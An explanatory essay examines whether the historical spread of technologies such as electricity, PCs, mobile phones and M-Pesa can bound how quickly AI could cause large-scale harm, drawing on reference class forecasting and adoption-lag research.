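# How fast technologies have changed society, and what that implies about the speed of harm from AI

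## Reference classes, base rates and the argument from past technologies

Reference class forecasting predicts how one case will turn out from how similar past cases did. Those past cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across them. Planners use the method to estimate what a railway will cost or when a building will open. Some writers on artificial intelligence use a looser version to estimate how soon AI could do large-scale damage. They look at how many years electricity, the telephone or the computer took to spread and disrupt the societies that adopted them, and they infer that AI will take roughly as long. A bolder inference is that AI cannot do large harm sooner than the fastest of those technologies could. Both inferences borrow from a method developed for a rather different kind of question.

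### The curriculum project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgement and decision making. As he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he put together a team of teachers and psychology students, along with Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development. After about a year of meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and had tried out a few lessons. Kahneman then had everyone write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft of the textbook to the ministry. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

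Next he asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox reported, with some embarrassment, that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of the ones that did, he could not think of any that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how the present team compared with those others in skill and resources. Fox said it was a little below average. The group discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took another eight years to finish. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

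Fox supplied both forecasts. His own written guess was among the optimistic ones, although he already knew the history of the other teams. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking. The inside view judges a case by its own particulars (here the number of chapters and the pace of writing so far), and the outside view judges it by similar past cases.

The inside view went wrong partly because the first chapters were easier than the later ones and the team was probably most committed early on. The bigger problem was that nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay the work. Other teams had presumably faced similar delays, so Fox's figure of seven to ten years already included them without anyone having to name them. This is the main argument for the outside view. Kahneman calls the match between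 the forecast and the actual eight years a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class will give a forecaster a rough idea of the answer.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers in the same major, which cannot be true of a whole group. Researchers first asked a second group for their own entrance scores and their peers' scores, which these students already knew. This group's average prediction was 20 percent lower, though still too high.

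### Three steps

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects. In his database of transport projects, actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, and forecasts had not become more accurate in seventy years. In his procedure, the forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The forecaster then compiles the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it.

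Suppose a town plans to build a library in 24 months. Its planners can estimate the delay without guessing what will go wrong by looking at ten similar libraries, which opened 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14 and 23 months late. The median delay is 6 months, so a forecast of 30 months is equally likely to be too short or too long. Eight of the ten libraries were at most 10 months late, so if the town wants an 80 percent chance of opening on time, it can announce 34 months.

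Real applications work the same way with more data. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects, of which 80 percent had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less. A manager who accepts a 20 percent risk of overspending on a motorway estimated at £100 million would therefore budget £132 million. The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. Using the figures for rail, Arup calculated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

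In the third step, the forecaster adjusts the estimate for the details of the new project. The British guidance let a promoter use a smaller markup if there was strong evidence that it had managed its risks better than usual. Arup looked for such evidence in Edinburgh and did not find it. Kahneman illustrates this step with the example of guessing a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city. If her son turns out to be the starting center of his high school basketball team, the guess should be higher. Kahneman calls the base rate the "anchor for further adjustments". The forecaster also widens the range of possible outcomes to something like the range in the class, because people who reason from the details of their own case tend to be too sure as well as too hopeful.

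### Which class?

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows which past cases count as similar. Suppose someone wants the probability that a particular aircraft will crash. They could use the crash rate of all aircraft, of all aircraft of this make, or of the aircraft that this company has flown in the last ten years. These rates differ, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one to use. Every case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem, though the logician John Venn had described it in 1876.

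The reference class problem arises even in bureaucratic settings. In the scheme that Flyvbjerg helped to draw up for the British government, guided buses on wheels count as road projects and guided buses on tracks count as rail. To have a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, road projects need a markup of 15 percent and rail projects need 40 percent. For a guided bus scheme budgeted at £100 million, the choice of category alone therefore changes the markup by £25 million.

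One proposed solution is to compare cases by the features that correlate with the outcome. A house's price varies with its number of bathrooms but not with its owner's eye colour, so a valuer should compare houses with similar numbers of bathrooms and ignore eye colour. This works well when there are thousands of sales to learn from. Kahneman offered more modest advice in a 2023 podcast interview, which the economics blog Conversable Economist excerpted. He suggested looking at the statistics for more than one class to which the problem belongs. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

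### From projects to technologies

A forecaster can use the same three steps to estimate how fast a new technology will change society, with earlier technologies in place of earlier roads, but two things are different.

The first is the size of the class. Flyvbjerg had 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. A list of technologies that changed whole societies would include steam power, electricity, the telephone, the car, the computer and the mobile phone, but it would be hard to extend past a few dozen without including much smaller inventions. This matters most at the ends of the distribution. The fastest tenth of 172 roads is 17 roads, whereas the fastest tenth of ten technologies is only one, so anything peculiar to that case carries over into the forecast. A short list also makes it hard to tell which features are associated with speed. If the two quickest technologies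 on a list of ten were both cheap and both ran on existing networks, we couldn't tell from the list alone whether the price or the network made them quick.

The other difference is that major technologies are not repetitions of one kind of task, as motorways largely are. Each motorway has a budget, a starting date, an opening date and a planner's forecast, and Flyvbjerg's distributions record the percentage by which such forecasts were wrong. Electricity had no planned completion date. To measure how long it took, someone has to decide when it began (with the discovery of the principles, say, or with the first power station) and what share of homes or factories counts as adoption. They then have to make matching decisions for the telephone and the car, which did different things for different buyers. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies".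 The projects he thinks benefit most are new to the people who run them but use well-known techniques. He also grants that an outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

### The speed limit argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the most influential of the writers who reason from past technologies to AI. Restating their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between improvements in AI capabilities and effects on society. Developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI,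 not when developers build it, and that effects will therefore be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly.

A speaker at a 2025 conference described a pattern that "we've seen over and over" in the spread of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have many uses across many industries (transcript, World Bank, 2025). Invention comes first. Innovation follows, because people do not use electricity directly and had to wait for appliances and a grid. Only then does the technology gradually spread through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

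Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a way of understanding causes, and they decline to forecast past a certain horizon. Other people draw a sharper conclusion from the same history, that harms from AI cannot arise faster than the fastest comparable technologies allowed. This is the speed limit argument, and it needs four premises:

1. Past technologies took years or decades to reach wide use.
2. A technology does large social harm only after it has come into wide use.
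3. AI belongs in the same reference class as those past technologies.
4. The record of past speeds limits how fast the next case can go.

The first premise is about adoption, the share of people, households or firms that use a technology at all. Forecasters have a fair amount of data on adoption, but they want to predict harm onset, the date at which a harm from a technology first becomes large, whether or not anyone has measured it yet. The second premise links the two by holding that large harm requires many users. This is a stronger claim than that risks arise from deployment, because a developer can deploy a system to only a handful of customers. If both premises hold, large harm has always come years after a technology's introduction.

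The third premise is the first to concern AI, and it raises the reference class problem again, because AI is software, a general-purpose technology and several other things. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects the comparison with ordinary technologies altogether. Someone could accept every date in the historical record and agree that AI belongs in it, but still question the fourth premise by asking whether the fastest speed so far is the fastest possible.

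The argument has a strong form and a weak form, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose the class holds ten technologies, and the time from first sale to first large harm was eight years for the quickest and thirty for the median. In the strong form, the shortest time is a limit, so AI will do no large harm in its first eight years on the market. In the weak form, the past cases give only a starting estimate. A forecaster begins near thirty years, with the spread of the ten cases around that figure, and then adjusts for what is particular to AI. The estimate might go down because AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, or up because regulators restrict its use in medicine. The starting estimate is Kahneman's anchor, and the adjustment is Flyvbjerg's third step.

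The two conclusions use different parts of the record. The limit depends on the single fastest case. If a historian found an eleventh technology that did large harm in three years, the limit would drop from eight years to three, but the starting estimate would hardly move. The strong conclusion also needs the fourth premise as it stands, while the weak one needs only the assumption that past speeds are some guide to the next, which is all that a planner assumes about libraries.

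Someone who treats the speed of past technologies as a limit has no need to prepare for early catastrophe, whereas someone who treats it only as a starting estimate has to give early catastrophe a probability, possibly a low one, and revise it as evidence comes in. Forecasters who assume that the world changes slowly can mean either view when they say that no technology has ever moved that fast.

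## How the speed of adoption is measured

The first premise of the speed limit argument is that past technologies took years or decades to reach wide use. The number of years depends on which events mark the start and end. The first computer built around a microprocessor appeared in 1973, and the first mass-market personal computer in 1981. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts the time from that mass-market machine to a computer in most American homes at about 20 years. Counting from 1973 gives about 28 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) also starts in 1973, and estimates that the PC took 14 years to arrive in the average country.

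The 20- and 28-year figures measure the time taken to reach a given level of adoption. The 14-year figure is an adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Neither measure includes intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a technology and what they use it for. A household with a PC in 2001 counted as one adopter whether its members wrote software on it or left it unused. Diffusion, the broadest of these terms, covers the whole spread of a technology, including the changes in work, skills and rules that make it useful.

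### The S-curve

Economists have described adoption with S-shaped curves since 1957, when Zvi Griliches studied how hybrid corn spread among farmers in the American Midwest. A few farmers planted the new seed early, most of the others then switched fairly quickly, and the last ones took their time. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, set out in a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. In slightly different notation, it is

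A(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where A(t) is adoption at time t, C is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. If p stands for A/C, the share of the ceiling reached so far, the formula rearranges to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − m)

The left side goes up by k every year, so two readings of p are enough to work out k. When adoption is at 10 percent of its ceiling, p/(1 − p) is 1/9. At 90 percent it is 9, which is 81 times as much. The time from 10 to 90 percent is therefore

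ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

If adoption climbs from 10 to 50 percent of its ceiling in five years, p/(1 − p) rises ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, and k is ln(9)/5, or about 0.44 a year. Dividing 4.39 by 0.44 gives ten years from 10 to 90 percent. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 50 to 90 percent takes the same five years as going from 10 to 50.

The speed of adoption is hard to measure while adoption is still rising, because nobody knows the ceiling yet. According to Gallup surveys that Appel and colleagues cite, 20 percent of US employees used AI at work in 2023 and 40 percent did in 2025. If every employee eventually uses it, k is about 0.49 and the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about nine years. If only half ever do, k is about 0.90 and the climb takes less than five years. Two readings aren't enough to determine which ceiling is right, or whether adoption is following a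 logistic curve at all.

The measure also leaves out the time before the 10 percent mark, which can be the slowest part of adoption. Clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach even 1 percent of their market, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. Nuclear power reached 1 percent within 20 years in France, but direct reduced iron, which is made without a blast furnace, took six decades.

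A logistic curve describes how a technology spreads but does not explain why it spreads that way. Adoption may start slowly because people learn about the technology from those who already have it. Or everyone may know about it from the start but adopt it at different times because some gain much more from it than others. Faster communication should speed up the next technology if slow word of mouth held back earlier ones, but it would make less difference if users were waiting until a technology was worth the cost to them.

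Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of a technology tends not to follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve when the data include how much each adopter uses it. The share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100 percent, but the amount of electricity each home uses can keep growing.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds an average of 45 years, which forecasters can use as a base rate. The technologies include steamships, railways, the telegraph, electricity, cars, MRI scanners and the internet.

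Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain in a draft of the same paper that they inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its growth in use, not from records of, say, its first steamship. Once income is accounted for, use tends to rise steeply just after a technology arrives and more gently later, so a country where use is still rising steeply in a given year probably started late. From the tonnage of merchant fleets, they inferred that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They count from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, which gives lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

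The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn took the general shape of each curve from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and assumed it held everywhere else. Of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, 394 produced an adoption date more than ten years before the invention. They dropped these and the least precise of the rest, and based their results on the remaining two thirds.

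The average lag of 45 years ends when a technology arrives in a country, so it leaves out the time the technology then took to reach most people there. But it gives a country that imported the technology a century late as much weight as the country that had it first. A few very long lags raise the average: in the draft, the mean was 47 years and the median 35. A harm can begin in whichever country adopts first, so a forecaster who wants to know how soon it could begin should look more at the earliest adopters than at the average. For steamships, that means using 25 years rather than about a century.

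Lags have also become much shorter. In the draft, technologies that appeared ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so it began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't go on forever, and lags have probably already stopped shrinking at this rate. The internet, which they date from 1983, had an average lag of only about six years on Comin and Mestieri's estimates. If lags kept falling from there by 4.3 years a decade, they would reach zero for technologies from the late 1990s.

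Comin and Mestieri estimate that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrinks by about 1 percent for each later year of invention. Extending their trend to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a lag of roughly eight years. Yet WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, because it ran on the existing internet. Part of this gap arises because WIPO counts ChatGPT as having reached a country once anyone there used it, whereas Comin and Mestieri infer arrival from the later growth of use. Even so, a forecaster relying on the trend would have expected AI to spread between countries much more slowly than it did.

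Not all newer technologies have been adopted faster. Fink and colleagues added six technologies to the earlier list, for a total of 31, and found an average lag of 41 years. They date solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and kidney transplants from the same year, but the average lag was 56 years for solar power and 14 years for kidney transplants.

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. Their main finding is that the gap between Western and non-Western countries narrowed in arrival dates but widened in intensity of use. The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones. But non-Western countries' intensity of use, relative to the Western average, dropped by about 0.5 percent for each later year of invention. They therefore typically used a technology about 40 percent less, relative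 to the West, than one invented a century earlier. So a technology can reach a country early and still have little effect there for decades.

Fink and colleagues report that this has reversed for mobile networks, and that developing countries use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because their data for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

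### Starting dates, denominators and missing failures

The choice of starting date can change the measured lag by decades. Fink and colleagues date the cellphone from the first call on a portable handset, in 1973, and get an average lag of 14 years. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009 and get an average of two years. Some of that difference is real, but some arises because they count from a prototype in one case and from a product on sale in the other. The effect is clearer for electric cars, which they date from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although their data begin only in 2010. The estimated lag is 37 years, with hardly any variation between countries. Most of it would vanish if they counted from the first year of large-scale sales.

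Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request) poses the same problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Google researchers had published the design it runs on, the transformer, in 2017. Measuring adoption from 2022 for ChatGPT but from 1973 for the PC compares a finished product with a prototype, which makes AI adoption look faster than it was.

The denominator matters as much. One popular measure, the time a product takes to reach 100 million users, has none. The foreword to WIPO (2026) contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month. The world had a little over a billion people in the 1840s and has about eight billion now, so 100 million people were perhaps one in twelve then and are one in eighty today. The United States did not have 100 million inhabitants until about 1915,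 so no invention could have reached 100 million Americans before then. The measure also counts someone who tries a free website once the same as someone who pays for a telephone line. And it can't be placed on a logistic curve without an estimate of how many people will eventually adopt the product. If four billion people eventually use chatbots, the first 100 million are 2.5 percent of them, well below the 10 percent at which the calculation above begins.

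Counting the people a product could serve is a poor way to measure adoption. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to mobile phones, PCs and language AI, and concluded that AI had skipped the slow early phase. Adoption of phones and PCs is usually measured by sales or ownership. For AI, the paper counted the speakers of every language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model. When the first such model adds Bengali, the count immediately rises by the number of Bengali speakers, even if none of them has used the model.

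Lists of technologies also tend to leave out failures. Comin and Mestieri selected their 25 technologies from a database of 104, keeping major ones with data from both rich and poor countries and from the early years of their spread. They assumed that these were representative of everything invented in the period. That seems doubtful, since an invention that never caught on is unlikely to have left usable records in dozens of countries. Its adoption lag would be effectively infinite, so leaving it out makes the average lag too short.

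Adding the failed technologies that this selection bias leaves out would lengthen the starting estimate in the weak form of the speed limit argument, but it would not change the limit in the strong form. A minor technology that spread very fast could change that limit, but a list of major technologies would probably leave it out too.

Recent technologies raise two further problems. First, there hasn't been time to observe long lags. The data of Fink and colleagues run to 2023, so they can't contain a 40-year lag for a technology launched in 2009. Countries that will get 4G late are missing from the data, which exaggerates the acceleration, though nobody can say by how much until those countries adopt it. Second, the estimates contain errors. Fink and colleagues accept estimates that put adoption up to ten years before invention, and for about a tenth of countries the estimated adoption of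 4G is a year or more before it existed. An error of a few years hardly matters for steamships, but it can be larger than the lag itself for the fastest technologies, on which the strong form relies.

### Generative AI on these measures

Most figures on the adoption of generative AI come from surveys. Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026). They also collected results from polls by Gallup and Pew, an analysis of ChatGPT's usage logs, and two surveys of American workers, one of them by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

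| Population | What counts as use | Date | Share | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults worldwide | ChatGPT | Mid-2025 | About 10% | ChatGPT logs |
| US adults | ChatGPT, ever | Early 2025 | 34% | Pew |
| US working-age people | Generative AI for work | Late 2024 and 2025 | 36–45% | Bick and others |
| US employees | AI at work, at least a few times a year | Mid-2025 | 45% | Gallup |
| US employees | AI at work, daily | Mid-2025 | 10% | Gallup |
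| Middlebury students | Generative AI for academic work | Winter 2024–25 | 82.5% | Contractor and Reyes |
| Middlebury students | The same, at least a few times a week | Winter 2024–25 | 36.8% | Contractor and Reyes |

All of these figures describe the first three years after ChatGPT's release, yet someone could make AI adoption look fast by quoting the figure for students, or slow by quoting the one for the world's adults or for employees who use AI every day. The result also depends heavily on how often people must use AI to be counted as users. In the Gallup figures, fewer than a quarter of the employees who used AI at all used it daily.

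At Middlebury, AI adoption among students rose from less than 10 percent before the spring of 2023 to more than 80 percent about two years later. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the growth rate k is about 1.8 per year, and adoption would climb from 10 to 90 percent in roughly two and a half years. Contractor and Reyes contrast this with the S-shaped curves of earlier technologies, but fast adoption can also follow an S-curve. They suggest that AI spread quickly because students already had the devices, paid nothing, and could replace several study tools with one. Only about a quarter of the students responded to the survey, but a separate student-run survey at the college found 85 percent adoption, and surveys at other American and British universities found similar shares.

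Appel and colleagues, citing research by Bick, Blandin and Deming, report that AI adoption reached in two years a level that took the internet about five. By this measure, AI spread about two and a half times as fast as the internet. This is a better comparison than the time each technology took to reach 100 million users, because it compares shares of a population.

Anthropic's own data cover conversations with its chatbot, Claude, not the number of users. Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In August 2025 this index was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria did. This looks like an extreme form of Comin and Mestieri's pattern, with almost no gap in when the technology arrived but a very large gap in how much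 it is used. However, the data cover only one company's product, and Nigerians may prefer another chatbot. The index also cannot show whether AI use is growing worldwide, because it only compares countries with one another.

The same researchers also studied how people use Claude, which a count of users doesn't measure. They found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 to 39 percent between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025.

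The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and it finds much lower rates of AI adoption than surveys of workers do. One reason is that each firm counts once, however many people it employs. Suppose a town has one firm with 910 employees and nine firms with ten employees each. If only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 45.5 percent of the town's workers use AI but only 10 percent of its firms do. Another reason is that workers often use AI on their own initiative. A clerk who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email counts as a user in Gallup's survey, while her employer may honestly report that the business doesn't use AI.

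The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and it then widened the question to cover any business function. An accountancy firm that used AI only to write job adverts could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. A chart that spans the change therefore mixes growth in adoption with the effect of the broader question.

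Some of the gap is real, though, because a person can start using a chatbot in a minute, while a firm may have to reorganise its work first. Appel and colleagues found signs that complex business uses depend on giving the model the right background information, which for some companies would mean an expensive overhaul of their data. But the firms that do adopt AI may use it intensively. In 77 percent of the business use in the study, Claude carried out tasks rather than helping a person with them, compared with about half of ordinary chatbot use.

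AI therefore still takes years to come into wide use, but for some groups it now takes about two. The group that matters depends on the harm. Adoption by firms is probably the best guide to the risk of mass layoffs, because employers decide whom to keep. If the concern is that students will stop writing their own essays, the relevant measure is adoption by students. Most students at Middlebury had taken up AI before the college had managed to explain its rules, which about a fifth of the students surveyed misunderstood.

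## Mobile phones and mobile money

The mobile phone spread faster than almost any earlier technology, and M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by text message, spread faster still. Forecasters who use history to estimate the maximum speed of technological change therefore rely heavily on these two cases. M-Pesa ran on phones that many Kenyans already owned, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much time existing infrastructure saves.

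### From the first call to majority use

An engineer at Motorola made the first call on a portable handset in 1973. Commercial cellular service began in Tokyo in 1979 and in Chicago in 1983, and it grew slowly. *Shrinking the Digital (and Financial) Divide* (Murphy, 2019) reports that 39 percent of Americans had a mobile subscription in 2000. The share passed half in about 2003, twenty years after the Chicago launch. Worldwide, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counted about 12 subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and about 50 by the end of 2007, 28 years after the Tokyo launch.

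Kenya had an expensive analogue mobile service from the early 1990s, but in 2000 only about 130,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the population, had a subscription. Murphy counts nearly 17 million subscriptions in 2008, a little over 40 per 100 Kenyans, and the country passed 50 per 100 in about 2010. Majority use therefore took roughly 17 years, with nearly all of the growth in the last ten. By that time phones had become much cheaper, and they had little competition from landlines, which peaked at only about 300,000 in 1999.

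These figures are for subscriptions, not people, so a trader with two SIM cards counts twice and a family that shares one phone counts once. The figure for households is higher. Suri and Jack's *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* reports that 96 percent of Kenyan households had a mobile phone by about 2016.

In 1999 Safaricom, which became Kenya's largest mobile operator, projected that the country would have 3 million mobile subscribers by 2020. Björkegren's *Digitization in Developing Societies* contrasts this with the 14 million that Safaricom alone had in 2009. A forecaster taking an outside view in 1999, with Kenyan landlines as the reference class, would probably have predicted even fewer subscribers than Safaricom did.

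### Sardines and millet

On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara, in the Indian state of Kerala, found no buyers for their sardines and dumped them in the sea. At two other markets within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish. A boat could usually visit only one market a day, and nobody at sea knew the prices on shore. In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) used the arrival of mobile phones on this coast to measure the effect of better information.

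Phone service reached three regions of the coast at different times, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews at 15 markets every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001, asking what they had caught, where they had sold it and at what price. He could therefore compare each region, before and after it got phones, with regions where phone access had not changed.

In the first region, the gap between the highest and lowest prices among the five markets averaged 7.60 rupees per kilogram before phones and 1.86 rupees afterwards, a fall of 5.74. Over the same period, the gap fell by 0.89 and 0.97 rupees in the two regions still waiting for service. Phones cannot explain those smaller declines, so Jensen subtracts them, which leaves an effect of a little under 5 rupees. Before phones, between 5 and 8 percent of crews failed to sell their catch on an average day,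 and afterwards none did. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 percent and the price of sardines fell by 4 percent, though each consumer gained very little because sardines were such a small part of a household's budget.

Fish prices converged within a few weeks of the start of mobile service. Fewer than 5 percent of the population had a mobile phone during the whole period, but between 60 and 75 percent of fishing crews eventually got one, starting with the crews of the largest boats. A crew that phones ahead and lands its catch where fish is scarce lowers the price for everyone at that market, including people without phones. Whether the effect came before or after phones were widely used therefore depends on whether one counts only fishermen or everyone in Kerala.

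Critics have attacked the study's methods and logic, and some later research contradicted its conclusions. But the timing is hard to dismiss, because prices converged three separate times, each just after phones arrived.

The economist Jenny Aker found a smaller effect in Niger, where operators extended coverage gradually between 2001 and 2006. She compared grain price differences between pairs of markets that had coverage with those between pairs that did not yet have it. Björkegren reports her 2010 estimate as a 10 to 16 percent reduction in price dispersion. The effect appeared within five years of the first service, when most of the population still had no coverage. Even in 2008, coverage reached about 90 percent of the agricultural markets in one sample but only about 44 percent of Niger's people. One reason the effect was smaller may be that traders can store millet and wait a week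 for a better price, while a fisherman's sardines are worthless by the next day.

Phones don't always have measurable effects of this kind. Björkegren also cites a 2009 study by Futch and McIntosh that found no evidence of broader welfare gains from a scheme providing village phones in Rwanda.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when these effects began. Jensen's paper came out ten years after prices first converged in Kerala, and Aker's nine years after phones reached Niger. Forecasters who want to know when harm begins need the date of the change itself, which researchers may establish only much later.

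### How M-Pesa works

Most Kenyans prepay for calls by buying airtime, usually on scratch cards, and their operators let them transfer it to other customers. People soon found they could use these transfers to send money. A worker in Nairobi could buy airtime and send it to her brother in a distant village, who could sell it to a neighbour for cash, perhaps at a small discount. M-Pesa turned this practice into a business, as Suri and Jack (2016) explain in *Supplementary Materials for The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*.

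With M-Pesa, the worker gives her cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper or airtime seller, who credits her account with the same amount of electronic money, known as e-float. She sends it to her brother by text message, and he exchanges it for cash at an agent near him. Safaricom holds customers' deposits in trust accounts at commercial banks and pays the agents a commission. According to Murphy, sending money 200 kilometres costs 35 Kenyan shillings by M-Pesa and 460 shillings by bus.

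Agents have to keep both cash and e-float. An agent who runs out of cash can't pay a withdrawal, whatever the customer's balance, so a second or third agent nearby is still useful. Safaricom required a prospective agent to open at least three shops and put 100,000 shillings (about $1,300 in 2010) into each. Many people in poorer districts could not afford this, and some pooled their money or ran a shop on behalf of an existing agent.

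Nick Hughes, an executive at Vodafone, the British company that part-owns Safaricom, proposed the system in 2003. The British government contributed £1 million and Vodafone matched it. The system was originally meant to handle small loans, but customers were more interested in sending money to one another. A pilot began in October 2005, and Safaricom launched M-Pesa nationally in March 2007.

M-Pesa had 20,000 customers after one month and 1 million after a year. It added several million active users a year from 2008 to 2011, and by 2017 it had 18 million. Early users were fairly well off. In 2008, 37 percent of them belonged to the richest quarter of the population and only 10 percent to the poorest. But by 2009, half of the households without a bank account had an M-Pesa account. Households with bank accounts had probably adopted it at least as quickly, which suggests that most Kenyan households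 were using M-Pesa within two or three years of its launch. This estimate is rough because the survey behind the 2009 figure oversampled places with many agents.

Adoption by individuals took longer, since a household counts as soon as one member signs up. Suri and Jack put the share of households with a user at 96 percent in 2016. About 78 percent of adults used M-Pesa that year, according to Gubbins (2017) in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*.

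### The effect on poverty

Using surveys from 2008 to 2010, Suri and Jack found that households without access to M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7 percent on average after a setback such as a lost job or a failed crop. Households with access did not cut theirs, because relatives and friends, some of them far away, sent them more money. M-Pesa therefore had a measurable effect on people's lives within about three years of its launch.

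Their better-known result, published in *Science* in 2016, is that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all households in Kenya, out of extreme poverty. They couldn't get this figure by comparing users with non-users, because users tended to be richer and better educated to begin with. They looked instead at how many agents had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, and then at how the household was doing in 2014. In slightly simplified notation, they estimated

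y = α + βΔA + φX + γ + ε

where y is the outcome, such as consumption per person, and ΔA is the increase in the number of nearby agents. X stands for the age and gender of the head of the household, γ for anything common to everyone in the same area, and ε for everything else. The coefficient β is then the effect of one extra agent, provided that agents did not choose to open near households that were going to prosper anyway.

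Suri and Jack argue that M-Pesa agents did not spread fastest where households were already better off. In the early years, Safaricom received more applications from would-be agents than it could assess, and it knew little about where applicants outside Nairobi were located. The growth in agents was largely unrelated to how well off households were in 2008. An older survey also showed that, before M-Pesa existed, households in places that later gained many agents had not been consuming more or coping better with setbacks.

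They found that each extra agent reduced the rate of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, by 0.7 percentage points. The average household gained 4.7 agents, so the average reduction was about 3.3 points. They got the figure of 194,000 by applying this reduction to roughly 6 million households, after leaving out Nairobi, the far north and a further 17 percent to allow for families the survey lost track of. The standard error of the 0.7 estimate is 0.2, so even if the method is sound, the data are consistent with anything from about 80,000 to 300,000 households.

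Households headed by women accounted for much of the gain. Their consumption per person was about 18.5 percent higher where six M-Pesa agents had opened nearby than where none had. Suri and Jack also estimate that M-Pesa led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation.

The study's own results are the strongest reason for caution. When Suri and Jack measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, instead of its level in 2014, they found a gain for households headed by women but none overall. Gubbins suggests that M-Pesa may have helped better-off households headed by men send money to poorer ones headed by women, which would reduce poverty without making Kenyans richer on average. He also points out that 64.5 percent of the households in the first survey lived in towns, more than double the national share, and that agents had spread faster where more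 people already used banks.

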